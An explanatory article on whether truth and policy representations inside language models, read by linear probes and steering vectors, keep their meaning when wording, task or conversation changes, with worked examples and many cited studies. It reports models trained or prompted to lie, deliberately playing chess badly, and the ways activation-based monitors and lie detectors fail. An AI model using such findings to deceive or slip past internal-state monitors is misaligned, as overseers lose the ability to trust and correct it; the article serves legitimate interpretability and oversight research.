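# Whether internal policy representations in language models stay stable when the context changes

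## What is an internal policy representation, and what would make it stable?

An internal policy representation is a pattern in a language model's activity that researchers interpret as standing for something that guides the model's choices, such as which statements it treats as true, which outcomes it prefers or which character it is playing. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further on conversation. A representation is stable if it keeps its meaning when the surrounding text changes. Researchers test for this in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

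Interest in this question comes largely from proposals to monitor models by reading their internal states. If false statements produce a recognisable pattern inside a model, an overseer could watch for that pattern and interrupt a conversation when it appears. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. Its written justification may not match the features that drove the recommendation, and reading its internal state might expose the difference. This kind of monitoring assumes that a pattern identified in one setting means the same thing in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that people usually make the same assumption when they use sparse autoencoders, networks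 that break a model's activity down into a large dictionary of features.

Most of the evidence on the question comes from open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, because anyone can download them and inspect their internal activity.

### How a language model turns text into a choice

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of computations called layers. After the last layer, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a good model given the prompt "New Orleans is in" gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Software then picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

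In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "Orleans" can reflect the "New" before it. A small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. The resulting numbers for each token at each layer are the model's activations. Because attention draws on all the earlier text, the same word has different activations in different contexts. Here, "context" means all the text the model has received before the point of measurement.

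A layer does not overwrite a token's vector. It adds to it, and the textbook-style treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l and Fₗ is the computation that layer l performs. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. They take most of their readings from it, since anything an early layer adds can persist for later layers to use.

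### A fixed policy and a consistent one

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards, a policy is a mapping from situations to actions. A thermostat has a very simple one: below 19 degrees, switch the heating on. Policies can also be probabilistic. For a language model, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, take the situation to be the prompt plus all the tokens produced so far, and the action to be the next token. The policy is then π(a | x), the probability of action a in context x. On a coarser view the action could be a whole answer, a refusal or a purchase. (Tan and colleagues also use the phrase "internal policy", but for something else: the next-token probabilities that result from decoding a middle layer as though it were the last.)

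Developers normally freeze a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, once training ends, so π stays the same from then on. A conversation changes only x, so a model that affirms a claim on the first turn and denies it on the tenth has applied the same mapping to two inputs. Herrmann and Levinstein accordingly separate two ways a model's beliefs could change. Training changes the weights, whereas information in a prompt can change what the model treats as true only while that prompt is in use.

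In this trivial sense every model with frozen weights has a constant policy. To say anything useful about consistency, one has to name the changes of context that ought not to matter and ask whether the model's behaviour survives them. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, supplies a definition that needs little adaptation. Let X be a set of contexts, let T be a set of changes that ought not to matter, and let t(x) be the context that results from applying change t to context x. The policy π is consistent with respect to T, within a tolerance ε, if

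TV( π(· | x), π(· | t(x)) ) ≤ ε  for every x in X and every t in T.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If a model answers a yes/no question with "yes" 90 percent of the time under one wording and 60 percent under another, the distance is 0.3. Højer points out that ordinary training, which rewards accurate text prediction, does not enforce this kind of invariance. At best the model learns regularities in its data that approximate it.

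If the actions are single tokens, the formula treats differently worded answers as different even when they mean the same thing. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, avoid this problem by defining consistency over pairs. If two inputs are related by R, their outputs must be related by S. In their main example, sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with the user), R holds between two requests that differ only in the preference the user reveals, and S holds between two answers with the same meaning. The rule also covers outputs that should change with the input. For example, a model that calls a statement true should call its negation false. Invariance requires f(g(x)) = f(x), where g alters the input. Equivariance, the more general condition, requires f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the output.

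The hard part is choosing T, because a user's suggestion is sometimes right. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give the example of a user who mentions liking answer A before asking what 2 + 2 is, and they trained models to respond as if the remark were absent. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four versions of this training to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared its effect on hints that named the correct answer with its effect on hints that named a wrong one. If the models had learned to tell the two apart, correct hints should have lost much less influence than wrong ones. Instead, correct hints lost between 1.10 and 1.32 times as much influence as wrong ones on Gemma, and between 1.24 and 1.36 times as much on Llama, excluding one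 method that barely worked on Llama. If T contains every bare suggestion, the training made these models more consistent, but if T contains only the wrong ones, it also made them disregard useful help. The formula doesn't settle which T is right, because that depends on whether a suggestion without an argument counts as evidence.

A model can also be consistent but useless. For example, a model that answers D to every multiple-choice question passes any test of invariance. Gupta and colleagues found a milder case in one of their Gemma models, which chose D on 54 percent of questions when no hint was present and so appeared more resistant to hints than it was. For this reason, Pres and colleagues recommend training for accuracy as well as consistency.

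Personas complicate T further, because a change of persona belongs in T for some requests and not for others. A persona is the character a model is playing, by default a helpful assistant. A novelist who asks for dialogue from a flat-earther wants false statements, so the persona should affect what the model writes. If the novelist later asks sincerely how ships navigate, the model should give the same answer it would give anyone else.

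### Directions, probes and steering

To connect this behavioural definition with internal activity, researchers mostly look for directions. A vector with several thousand entries is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space along which a concept is supposed to vary. The idea became popular in 2013 with vectors for single words, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". In 2022 Elhage and colleagues generalised it to the linear representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

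*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For instance, transformer language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed case is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim is testable only if it specifies a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

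Their survey illustrates how much the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello and looked for the state of the board in its activations. They got 62 to 75 percent right when they classified stones as black or white, but 99 percent when they classified them by whether they belonged to the player about to move. The dataset also matters, because changing the context changes the distribution of texts on which the claim has to hold (a distribution shift). Success on short factual questions therefore does not by itself establish anything about long conversations.

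The usual instrument for reading a direction is a linear probe, a small classifier that turns an activation vector h into a score:

s(h) = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w · h is the sum of each weight times its matching entry. In a probe for truth, a positive score means "true" and a negative one means "false". Researchers fit w and b using activations from examples whose labels they know.

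Lampinen and colleagues, for instance, wrote yes/no questions, completed each with both possible answers, and recorded the activations at the token "Yes" or "No". They fitted the probe on 90 percent of a set of general questions and checked it on the rest. To summarise the result they used a margin, which for a single question is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the incorrect one:

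m = s(h⁺) − s(h⁻) = w · (h⁺ − h⁻)

The constant b cancels, and so does anything that a change of context adds equally to both answers. A positive margin means the probe ranks the two answers correctly, and a negative margin means the reading has flipped. Researchers can carry a probe into a new context unchanged, which makes it a frozen probe, or retrain it on examples from that context, which makes it a refitted probe.

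Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The experimenter replaces h with h + αv while the model is running, where v is a direction and α sets the strength of the push, and then looks for a change in behaviour. A probe's weights w and a steering vector v are both lists of numbers of the same length, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that they are different mathematical objects. If the first coordinate of the activation space is rescaled so that all its values double, a displacement of (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), but a probe weight of (1, 0) has to become (½, 0) to keep the probe's scores the same. Treating one as the other therefore requires a decision about how to measure lengths and angles, and evidence that a probe is stable doesn't automatically show that the corresponding steering vector is stable.

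### Four things that "stable" can mean

Suppose researchers have found a truth direction using short factual questions and now examine the same model in the middle of a long conversation. If they only want to know whether the information is still there, they can refit the probe on labelled examples from the conversation and check whether it separates true answers from false ones. This is a weak requirement, and a probe can even meet it by accident, because a vector with thousands of entries gives the probe enough freedom to separate almost any small set of examples. Researchers therefore have to test the refitted probe on questions left out of its training. They also need correct labels from the new context, which someone monitoring a live conversation usually doesn't have.

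A monitor needs more than this, because its frozen probe must still give the right labels. Herrmann and Levinstein set a similar requirement, which they call uniformity, that a single decoding scheme work across different subjects. If a model stores truth along the same line for every subject but reverses the line's direction for some, they count that as two schemes. When a frozen linear probe works in a new context, a refitted one should work there too, given enough examples, but a refitted probe can work where the frozen one fails. Much of the apparent disagreement in this field arises because one group reports results from refitted probes and another from frozen ones.

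Stability can also mean that the same steering push, at the same strength, changes behaviour in the same way in both contexts. Lampinen and colleagues found one conversation after which a push towards "yes" produced more "no" answers. A frozen probe's accuracy does not rule this out. The probe reads the activations at one layer, while the effect of a push depends on how all the later layers respond to it, which also varies with context.

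Finally, the direction should keep playing the same role in the model's choices. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding holds a version of this condition, under which a pattern counts as a representation only if the system uses the information in it to perform its task. A probe cannot establish this, because a model may compute information and never use it. Steering provides better evidence but can mislead, because a large artificial change to the activations may affect the output through a mechanism that ordinary activations never trigger.

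A better test is to transplant activations from one prompt into another and see whether the model's choice changes to match. Irpan and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B, using questions that came with a suggested wrong answer. When they overwrote the activations with those from the same question without the suggestion, the model avoided the suggested answer 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. Overwriting only layer 20 gave 65 percent. The suggestion therefore acted largely through the activations they replaced, in more than one layer. But they transplanted whole vectors, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any single direction. Showing that a particular direction keeps its role would require transplanting only the component along that direction and repeating the experiment in each context.

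Herrmann and Levinstein raise a further difficulty with truth representations. An accurate representation of the facts helps a model both to inform and to deceive, but the answers it gives in the two cases are opposite. A truth direction could therefore stay fixed, and a frozen probe could keep reading it correctly, while the model reverses how it uses that direction. This means stable probe readings are compatible with an inconsistent policy. Probe readings can also become inconsistent while behaviour stays the same, if later layers adjust to the changed representation.

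### A worked example

A model with two dimensions shows how a frozen probe and a refitted probe can give different results. The frozen probe has weights w = (1, 0), a vector of length 1, and b = 0. In the original context, true answers are at (2, 0) and false answers are at (−2, 0). The line from false to true has length 4 and points in the same direction as w, so the margin is 4.

Now suppose that in a new context this line keeps its length and its midpoint but turns by an angle θ. The margin of the frozen probe becomes

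m = 4 cos θ

A refitted probe, also of length 1, can turn along with the line, and it finds the full separation of 4 at every angle.

| Angle θ | Frozen probe's score, true answers | Frozen probe's score, false answers | Margin, frozen probe | Margin, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| 60° | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 120° | −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 180° | −2 | 2 | −4 | 4 |

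At 90 degrees, the frozen probe can't distinguish true answers from false ones. At 120 degrees, it labels every answer wrongly, but the error can't be detected from its scores alone because they still fall into two clearly separated groups. Steering along the old direction would also have the wrong effect, because a push of length 4 along w now moves an activation 2 units towards the false end of the new line.

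Random drift is unlikely to cause a flip of this kind. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. Drift therefore tends to bring the margin close to zero, in this case from 4 to about 0.06, and a margin of −2 requires some systematic cause.

One such cause involves no rotation. Take four questions, each with a margin of 4, and let the true and false answers to three of them swap places in the new context while the fourth stays put. The margins are then −4, −4, −4 and 4, and their average is −2, the same as for a rotation of 120 degrees, but here three questions have changed sides on a line that has not moved. A refitted probe helps to distinguish the two cases. After a rotation it can recover all four answers, while after the swap no probe along the old line can get more than three right. Checking each question separately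 also helps, because a rotation of the shared line affects them all equally. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, questions on the topic of the conversation flipped while general questions largely kept their sides, which a single rotation of everything cannot produce.

The argument of Yao and colleagues implies that the angles in the table, like lengths, depend on how one chooses to measure the space. Doubling the scale of the second coordinate moves the line from 120 degrees to about 106 and increases its length from 4 to about 7.2, but the frozen probe's margin is still −2. Because the score of a given probe on a given activation doesn't depend on this choice, reports that a direction "rotated by so many degrees" are weaker evidence than reports of what a frozen probe got right and wrong.

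### Do concepts stay put?

Much work on steering treats a concept as the same vector in every context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested this assumption on 23 base models (models without conversational training) from six families. They placed each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that drew attention to its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. They then measured how each word's vector changed from the neutral sentence to the others.

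The words moved in only partly similar directions. Their movements typically differed from the average direction by roughly 38 to 50 degrees, depending on the model and layer, whereas unrelated movements would differ by about 90 degrees. Abstract words scattered more widely than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

This result comes from single words in one-line templates, and judgements of truth may behave differently. It is still relevant to whether a probe will keep working when the context changes. The margin subtracts one answer's score from the other's, which cancels any movement the two answers share. Movement specific to each answer remains, and if it is large enough and in the wrong direction, the frozen probe will rank the two answers in the wrong order.

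## Do probes survive a change of wording, task or subject matter?

The simplest change of context is a new set of statements, with no conversation involved. Researchers score the statements with a frozen probe and usually report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

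Early results were promising. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 method by Burns and colleagues that appends "True" and "False" to statements and searches, without labels, for a direction consistent with the logic of negation. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark trained probes on labelled statements and reported that these also worked on other topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) lists some of their scores on Llama 2. A probe trained on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations with 97 percent accuracy. Probes did less well on negated statements. One trained on sentences that place cities in countries classified 75 percent of the negated versions correctly in the 13-billion-parameter model, but only 37 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model, where guessing would give 50.

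### Why negation reverses a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced this failure through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Their simplest task uses sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the next uses negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They trained a separate linear probe at each of the model's 32 layers, using the activations at the final full stop. The probes trained on plain sentences were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes separated true from false statements well for both kinds of sentence.

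Their explanation builds on a 2024 paper by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, which describes truth with two directions instead of one. In simplified form, the activation for a statement is

h = μ + τg + τpq

where μ is an average, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction g carries truth regardless of negation, while q carries the product τp. For the city sentences this product has a concrete meaning. It is +1 whenever the city and the country belong together, even in the false sentence "Paris is not in France", where both τ and p are −1.

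A probe trained only on plain sentences can't distinguish g from q, because p is always +1. It therefore points roughly along g + q. If g and q are perpendicular, the probe's margins are

plain sentences: 2(|g|² + |q|²)
negated sentences: 2(|g|² − |q|²)

so the reading flips on negated sentences whenever q is the longer of the two. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth each direction explained. At layer 7, q explained about 38 percent and g about 10 percent. Using these shares as the squared lengths, the margin on negated sentences should be about −0.58 times the margin on plain ones. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about 33 percent, which gives a margin of zero. After that g took over. A real probe need not point exactly along g + q, but the calculation reproduces the observed flip and recovery.

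The early layers thus mostly represent whether the city and the country match, and the model processes the "not" in later layers. On this account, the early probe read this match rather than truth, and the two coincide in sentences without "not".

### Harder tasks and explicit instructions

Poulis and colleagues also varied the amount of work needed to check a statement. Some of their statements make a claim about a list of five cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", and others are equations with one, two or three operations. Probes for simple facts worked best in the early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists worked best in later layers, so no single layer suited every task.

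Probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on counting over two cities, which a model can do by comparing the two facts directly, reached only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the lists of five reached 0.82, so the model did represent whether those statements were correct, but the first probe's direction missed most of that information. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. Even probes trained on the harder equations performed poorly, possibly because a model of this size has not computed the answer by the full stop. Harder statements were also longer, and the study did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

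How general a truth direction appears also depends partly on whether the model has been asked to judge truth. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the best directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those for bare statements. Some frozen probes lost much of their accuracy at particular layers. But different wordings of the instruction produced similar directions, and adding instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on single operations scored 0.96 on bare statements and 1.00 with instructions.

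### Rewording with refitted probes

A frozen probe can fail because the model has changed how it represents truth or because the probe was poor to begin with. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to rule out the second possibility by refitting the probe for each reworded set of statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated sentences, put them in Yoda's word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models from four families on four datasets.

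To grade how unusual each version was, they used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens) )

where N is the number of tokens and uᵢ is the i-th token. A model that gives every token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. For OLMo, a model whose training data is public, higher perplexity went with rarer word sequences in that data. The researchers then fitted a line to the AUROC of each reworded set against its average perplexity. A steeper downward slope meant a more fragile representation.

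On simple true/false statements, probe scores for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and declined as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.43 for linear probes and −0.46 for non-linear ones. With the non-linear probe, Haller and colleagues found the steepest decline in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B (−1.53), and the shallowest in Gemma 3 4B (−0.07). Restricting the test to questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly did not flatten the slope. But when the researchers asked the models directly whether a statement was true and read the probability of the answer, larger Llama models were slightly more robust.

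These slopes are better for ranking models than for measuring the size of the effect. The paper describes them as standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be steeper than −1, so the scaling must be of some other kind. There is also the question of how much a damaged sentence still reveals. If a typo turns one city's name into another's, no probe should recover the original truth value. Garg shows how much this can matter, using small transformers trained on a statistical task for which the best possible score is known. When the data became noisier, the probe's score (here the share of variance explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The simplest inputs alone could explain 0.01 before the change and 0.09 after it. The share of the available range that the probe captured was therefore

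before: (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78
after: (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

and the apparent loss came from the data. Some of the decline that Haller and colleagues found could have the same cause, particularly for heavy typos. This is a less convincing explanation for Yoda-style word order, which preserves every word.

### A change of style and a change of exam

Comparisons between datasets usually change several things at once, including the style, the topic and the way people wrote the wrong answers. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated these changes. They took 500 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet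 talk. They trained linear probes on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then froze the probes.

| What changed | Average fall in AUROC, from 0.775 |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 (own baseline) |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Exam corpus, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam corpus, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is largely robust to changes of style but breaks under some changes of corpus. The contrast is real but weaker than that. The probes started only 0.275 above chance, and they lost about a third of that margin when the style changed and about three quarters on MedMCQA. The researchers also reported each style's result at the layer that did best on that style's test set, but fixed the layer in advance for the new exams. Under other ways of choosing the layer, the loss from a change of style ranges from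 0.08 to 0.16. A loss of 0.16 is larger than the loss on MMLU-medical but smaller than the loss on MedMCQA.

To find out why MedMCQA differed, the researchers rewrote 100 of its questions in MedQA's format and left the answers unchanged. The AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals, which rules out format as the cause of the drop in performance. The effects of style and specialty together were too small to explain it. The remaining explanation is how the exam writers constructed the questions, probably including how tempting they made the wrong answers, but the study did not test this directly.

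AUROC is also limited because it measures only ranking, whereas an overseer has to choose a score above which to raise an alarm. For one of the medical models, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction once on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. The median AUROC was 0.96, but with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of cases, the direction caught a median of only half of those it should have.

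### Surface cue or different encoding?

A frozen probe may fail in a new context because it learned a surface cue, such as answer length, that predicted truth only in the original data. Or it may have found the concept, but the model encodes that concept differently in the new context. A refitted probe and a text-only classifier help to distinguish these explanations. The classifier uses only the words and letter sequences in the statements, and is trained and tested on the same datasets as the frozen probe.

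| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Wording-only classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | At chance | The two contexts share a representation |
| Fails | Works | Fails in the same way | A surface cue is enough to explain the failure |
| Fails | Works | At chance | The model encodes the concept differently, or the probe found a related concept |
| Fails | Fails | Any result | The concept is no longer readable this way, or the text no longer settles the answer |

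Garg ran the wording-only test on the results of Marks and Tegmark. When trained on number comparisons and tested on translations, the wording-only classifier got 49 percent right, against 97 percent for the probes, so shared wording can't explain the probes' success. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the classifier got 0 percent right, because the same numbers now implied the opposite answer. On this second test, the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model got 7 percent, which a surface cue could fully explain. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model got 55 percent, so it had learned something beyond the wording, but not enough to be useful.

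The negation result belongs in the third row. A linear wording-only classifier trained on the plain city sentences got 47 percent of the negated ones right, close to chance. Matching Paris with France requires knowledge from the model, so the early probe had found a related concept. Haller and colleagues also found that negation did not harm their refitted non-linear probes, so the problem lies in the frozen probe and not in what the model represents. Their results for typos and unusual word order belong in the fourth row because refitting did not fix those probes.

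The medical results are more mixed. Training on all four styles recovered 0.061 of the average loss of 0.095, so much of the loss came from the probe's narrow training. For MedMCQA, ruling out other explanations suggests that cues in how people wrote the answers explain the result, but a test that changed only the wording would provide stronger evidence.

Bhandari and colleagues designed labels to keep a probe from relying on surface cues. They let a model answer trivia questions, appended "True" to one copy of each answer and "False" to another, and trained a probe to detect whether the appended word was right. Correct and incorrect answers each appeared equally often in both classes, so the probe could not succeed using length and style alone. On Gemma 2 2B, a probe trained with ordinary labels scored 0.77 on new questions from the same dataset but 0.65 and 0.54 on two other datasets. With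 balanced labels, the scores were 0.76, 0.74 and 0.65. Across three models, balancing improved five of six transfers to another dataset, which suggests that cues in the answers had caused part of the drop. However, the researchers also moved the point of measurement from the end of the answer to the appended word, so balancing may not explain all of the improvement.

A probe trained on two contexts can succeed in both even if they don't share a direction. For example, if truth lies along one direction in the first context and a perpendicular one in the second, a probe that uses the sum of the two directions will succeed in both. Success in a third context that was not used in training is better evidence of a shared direction.

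### Detectors for different kinds of lie

Lie detectors face a similar problem, since a model can lie by misstating a fact, hiding an ability or misdescribing its reasoning. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors tested on several kinds of lie in Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) failed to generalise from one kind to another. This may have been because earlier detectors had learned from artificial lies that the models would not have produced themselves.

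Hopkins and colleagues tested whether lie detectors transfer between kinds of lie by getting open-weight models to lie in 12 settings. They first asked a question neutrally, then applied pressure and looked for contradictions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, so the detectors could use the whole network instead of a single direction. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lie. For example, training on false denials of one ability helped detect models that deliberately played chess badly, while training on factual lies did not help with roleplay.

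Success across topics can therefore be misleading. *Rift* (2026) describes a linear probe on Qwen2.5 1.5B that separated lies from honest answers perfectly when transferred between geography, science and history. The paper cautions that the probe may have detected the surface structure of the responses. Changing the subject would not remove such a cue if all the lies shared it, and each subject had only 12 facts.

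A probe may also appear to fail because the labels are wrong. A model playing a company spokesperson may represent different things as true while in that role, and if so, it isn't lying when it contradicts its neutral answer. When Hopkins and colleagues used GPT-5 to review the labels, it changed about a quarter of them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that for many earlier models trained to lie, no one had shown that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning gave evidence of their beliefs. In their tests, detectors improved with model capability when a prompt caused the lying, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities got much worse when training had caused it.

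### Which answers last?

An average score for a dataset hides differences between individual facts. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EpiStableBench to measure these differences. The benchmark has 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, with 76,766 questions that vary their wording, format, surrounding text and language. The researchers tested 16 models from four families without training a truth probe. They recorded each model's activations just before it answered and measured how far these were from its activations for the original question.

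Many of these movements are common to all items. Shi and colleagues estimated the shared part with a single rotation, rescaling and shift for each kind of change, and removed it. They then divided each item's remaining movement by the typical distance between two items of the same type. With d as the resulting ratio, their stability score is essentially

latent state stability = 1 / (1 + d)

An item scores 0.5 if it has moved as far as the distance to a typical neighbour. A second metric, knowledge topology stability, measures whether items of the same type keep the same pattern of distances from one another.

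The shared part accounted for 93 to 96 percent of the squared movement, so most of the change was systematic. This helps explain how a frozen probe could fail while the facts keep their positions relative to one another. However, the figure also includes uniform shifts, which don't change the probe's margin.

When Qwen2.5 7B had originally answered a question correctly, its answer stayed correct under other kinds of rewording 83.8 percent of the time for the more stable items and 66.3 percent for the less stable ones. Some of this difference may reflect how easy or well known the facts are. In predicting whether an item's answer would change, adding the item's remaining movement to the model, the type of fact and the kind of change improved AUROC by only 1.2 points.

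Larger models were not consistently more stable. Qwen2.5 was more accurate but less stable at 32 billion parameters than at 14 billion. In the Llama 3 family, stability on facts rose with each increase in size, from 0.427 in the smallest model to 0.638 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Haller and colleagues found the opposite ordering with their non-linear probes, so whether larger Llama models have more fragile knowledge depends on the measure.

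The other benchmark, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), tests whether a model still calls true statements "true" after it is given claims that have no real-world truth value. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 21 models. Some of the added claims came from known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and others concerned invented places such as "Norminsk". The researchers put 100 of these claims before a question about a real fact and counted how often a model withdrew a statement it had previously called true, either by denying it or by answering "neither true nor false". For city locations, the median model withdrew about half of the statements after claims about invented places (51 or 53 percent, depending on how the names were made), but 27 percent after claims from known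 fiction. The withdrawn statements often involved ambiguous names, rare words or technical terms.

Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes, in which the classification of fewer than 2 percent of the city statements changed. For this version, the researchers relabelled the invented or fictional claims as true and retrained the probe. They did not put those claims in front of the statements, so the activations for the real facts were the same before and after. The low figure therefore shows that the probe's boundary barely depends on the labels of made-up claims. It does not show that the models' internal beliefs stayed the same while their answers changed. Testing that would require measuring the activations with the 100 claims in front of the statements.

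## Do representations of truth keep their meaning during a conversation?

Testing whether a conversation changes what a truth probe measures requires recording the model's activations with the conversation placed before the question. Lampinen and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B. In two role-playing conversations, the true and false answers to certain questions swapped sides along a direction that had separated them correctly at the start. The model's own answers to those questions also changed.

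### How the measurement works

The researchers used two kinds of yes/no question. General questions have answers that no conversation should change, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" or "Are you a large language model?" Topic questions concern the subject of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences). A language model drafted the questions and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became correct, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones by hand. Because of this pairing, "yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions. A model that says "yes" to everything therefore scores 50 percent, and a probe that only distinguishes the word "Yes" from the word "No" has a total margin of about zero.

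The researchers placed each question after the conversation and supplied the reply themselves, so they could take a reading at the answer token for both answers, including the one the model would not have given. They then added up the margins for the whole set. A negative total means the wrong answers score higher overall, although the right answer may still score higher on some questions. They tracked this total turn by turn, counting a user message and the model's reply as one turn. Turn 0 is the question with nothing before it.

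### Opposite day

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a probe on general questions at turn 0 and tested it on a three-turn conversation in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, in which the model places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica and calls the Earth larger than the sun. At turn 0, the probe cleanly separated true and false answers to questions it had not seen. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A probe for ethics, trained the same way on ethical questions, also reversed. Gemma followed the instruction, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent.

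It would be a mistake to conclude that Gemma had lost track of the facts, because the probe may never have measured truth. In its training examples, the true answer was always also the answer that a helpful assistant is supposed to give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this overlap perfect aliasing and isolates it in a small game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. On ally trials the true answer and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained on one is also a probe trained on the other. On rival trials they are opposites, so for any such probe

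AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials. Because the prescribed answer on those trials was false, this is a nearly perfect score for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations. It had about twice as many training examples, so the mixture of contexts may not explain the whole gain. It may also have detected a copy of the true bit retained from the prompt, which stated it outright.

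Small differences in training data can determine which of the two meanings a probe learns. Jayabahu also instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, using several versions of the instruction. On one version's rival trials, a probe refitted on that version's ally trials scored 0.080, while a probe trained on another version and not refitted scored 0.986. Both had classified new ally trials perfectly, but truth and expectation coincide on ally trials, so those results could not show which one each probe would track on rival trials.

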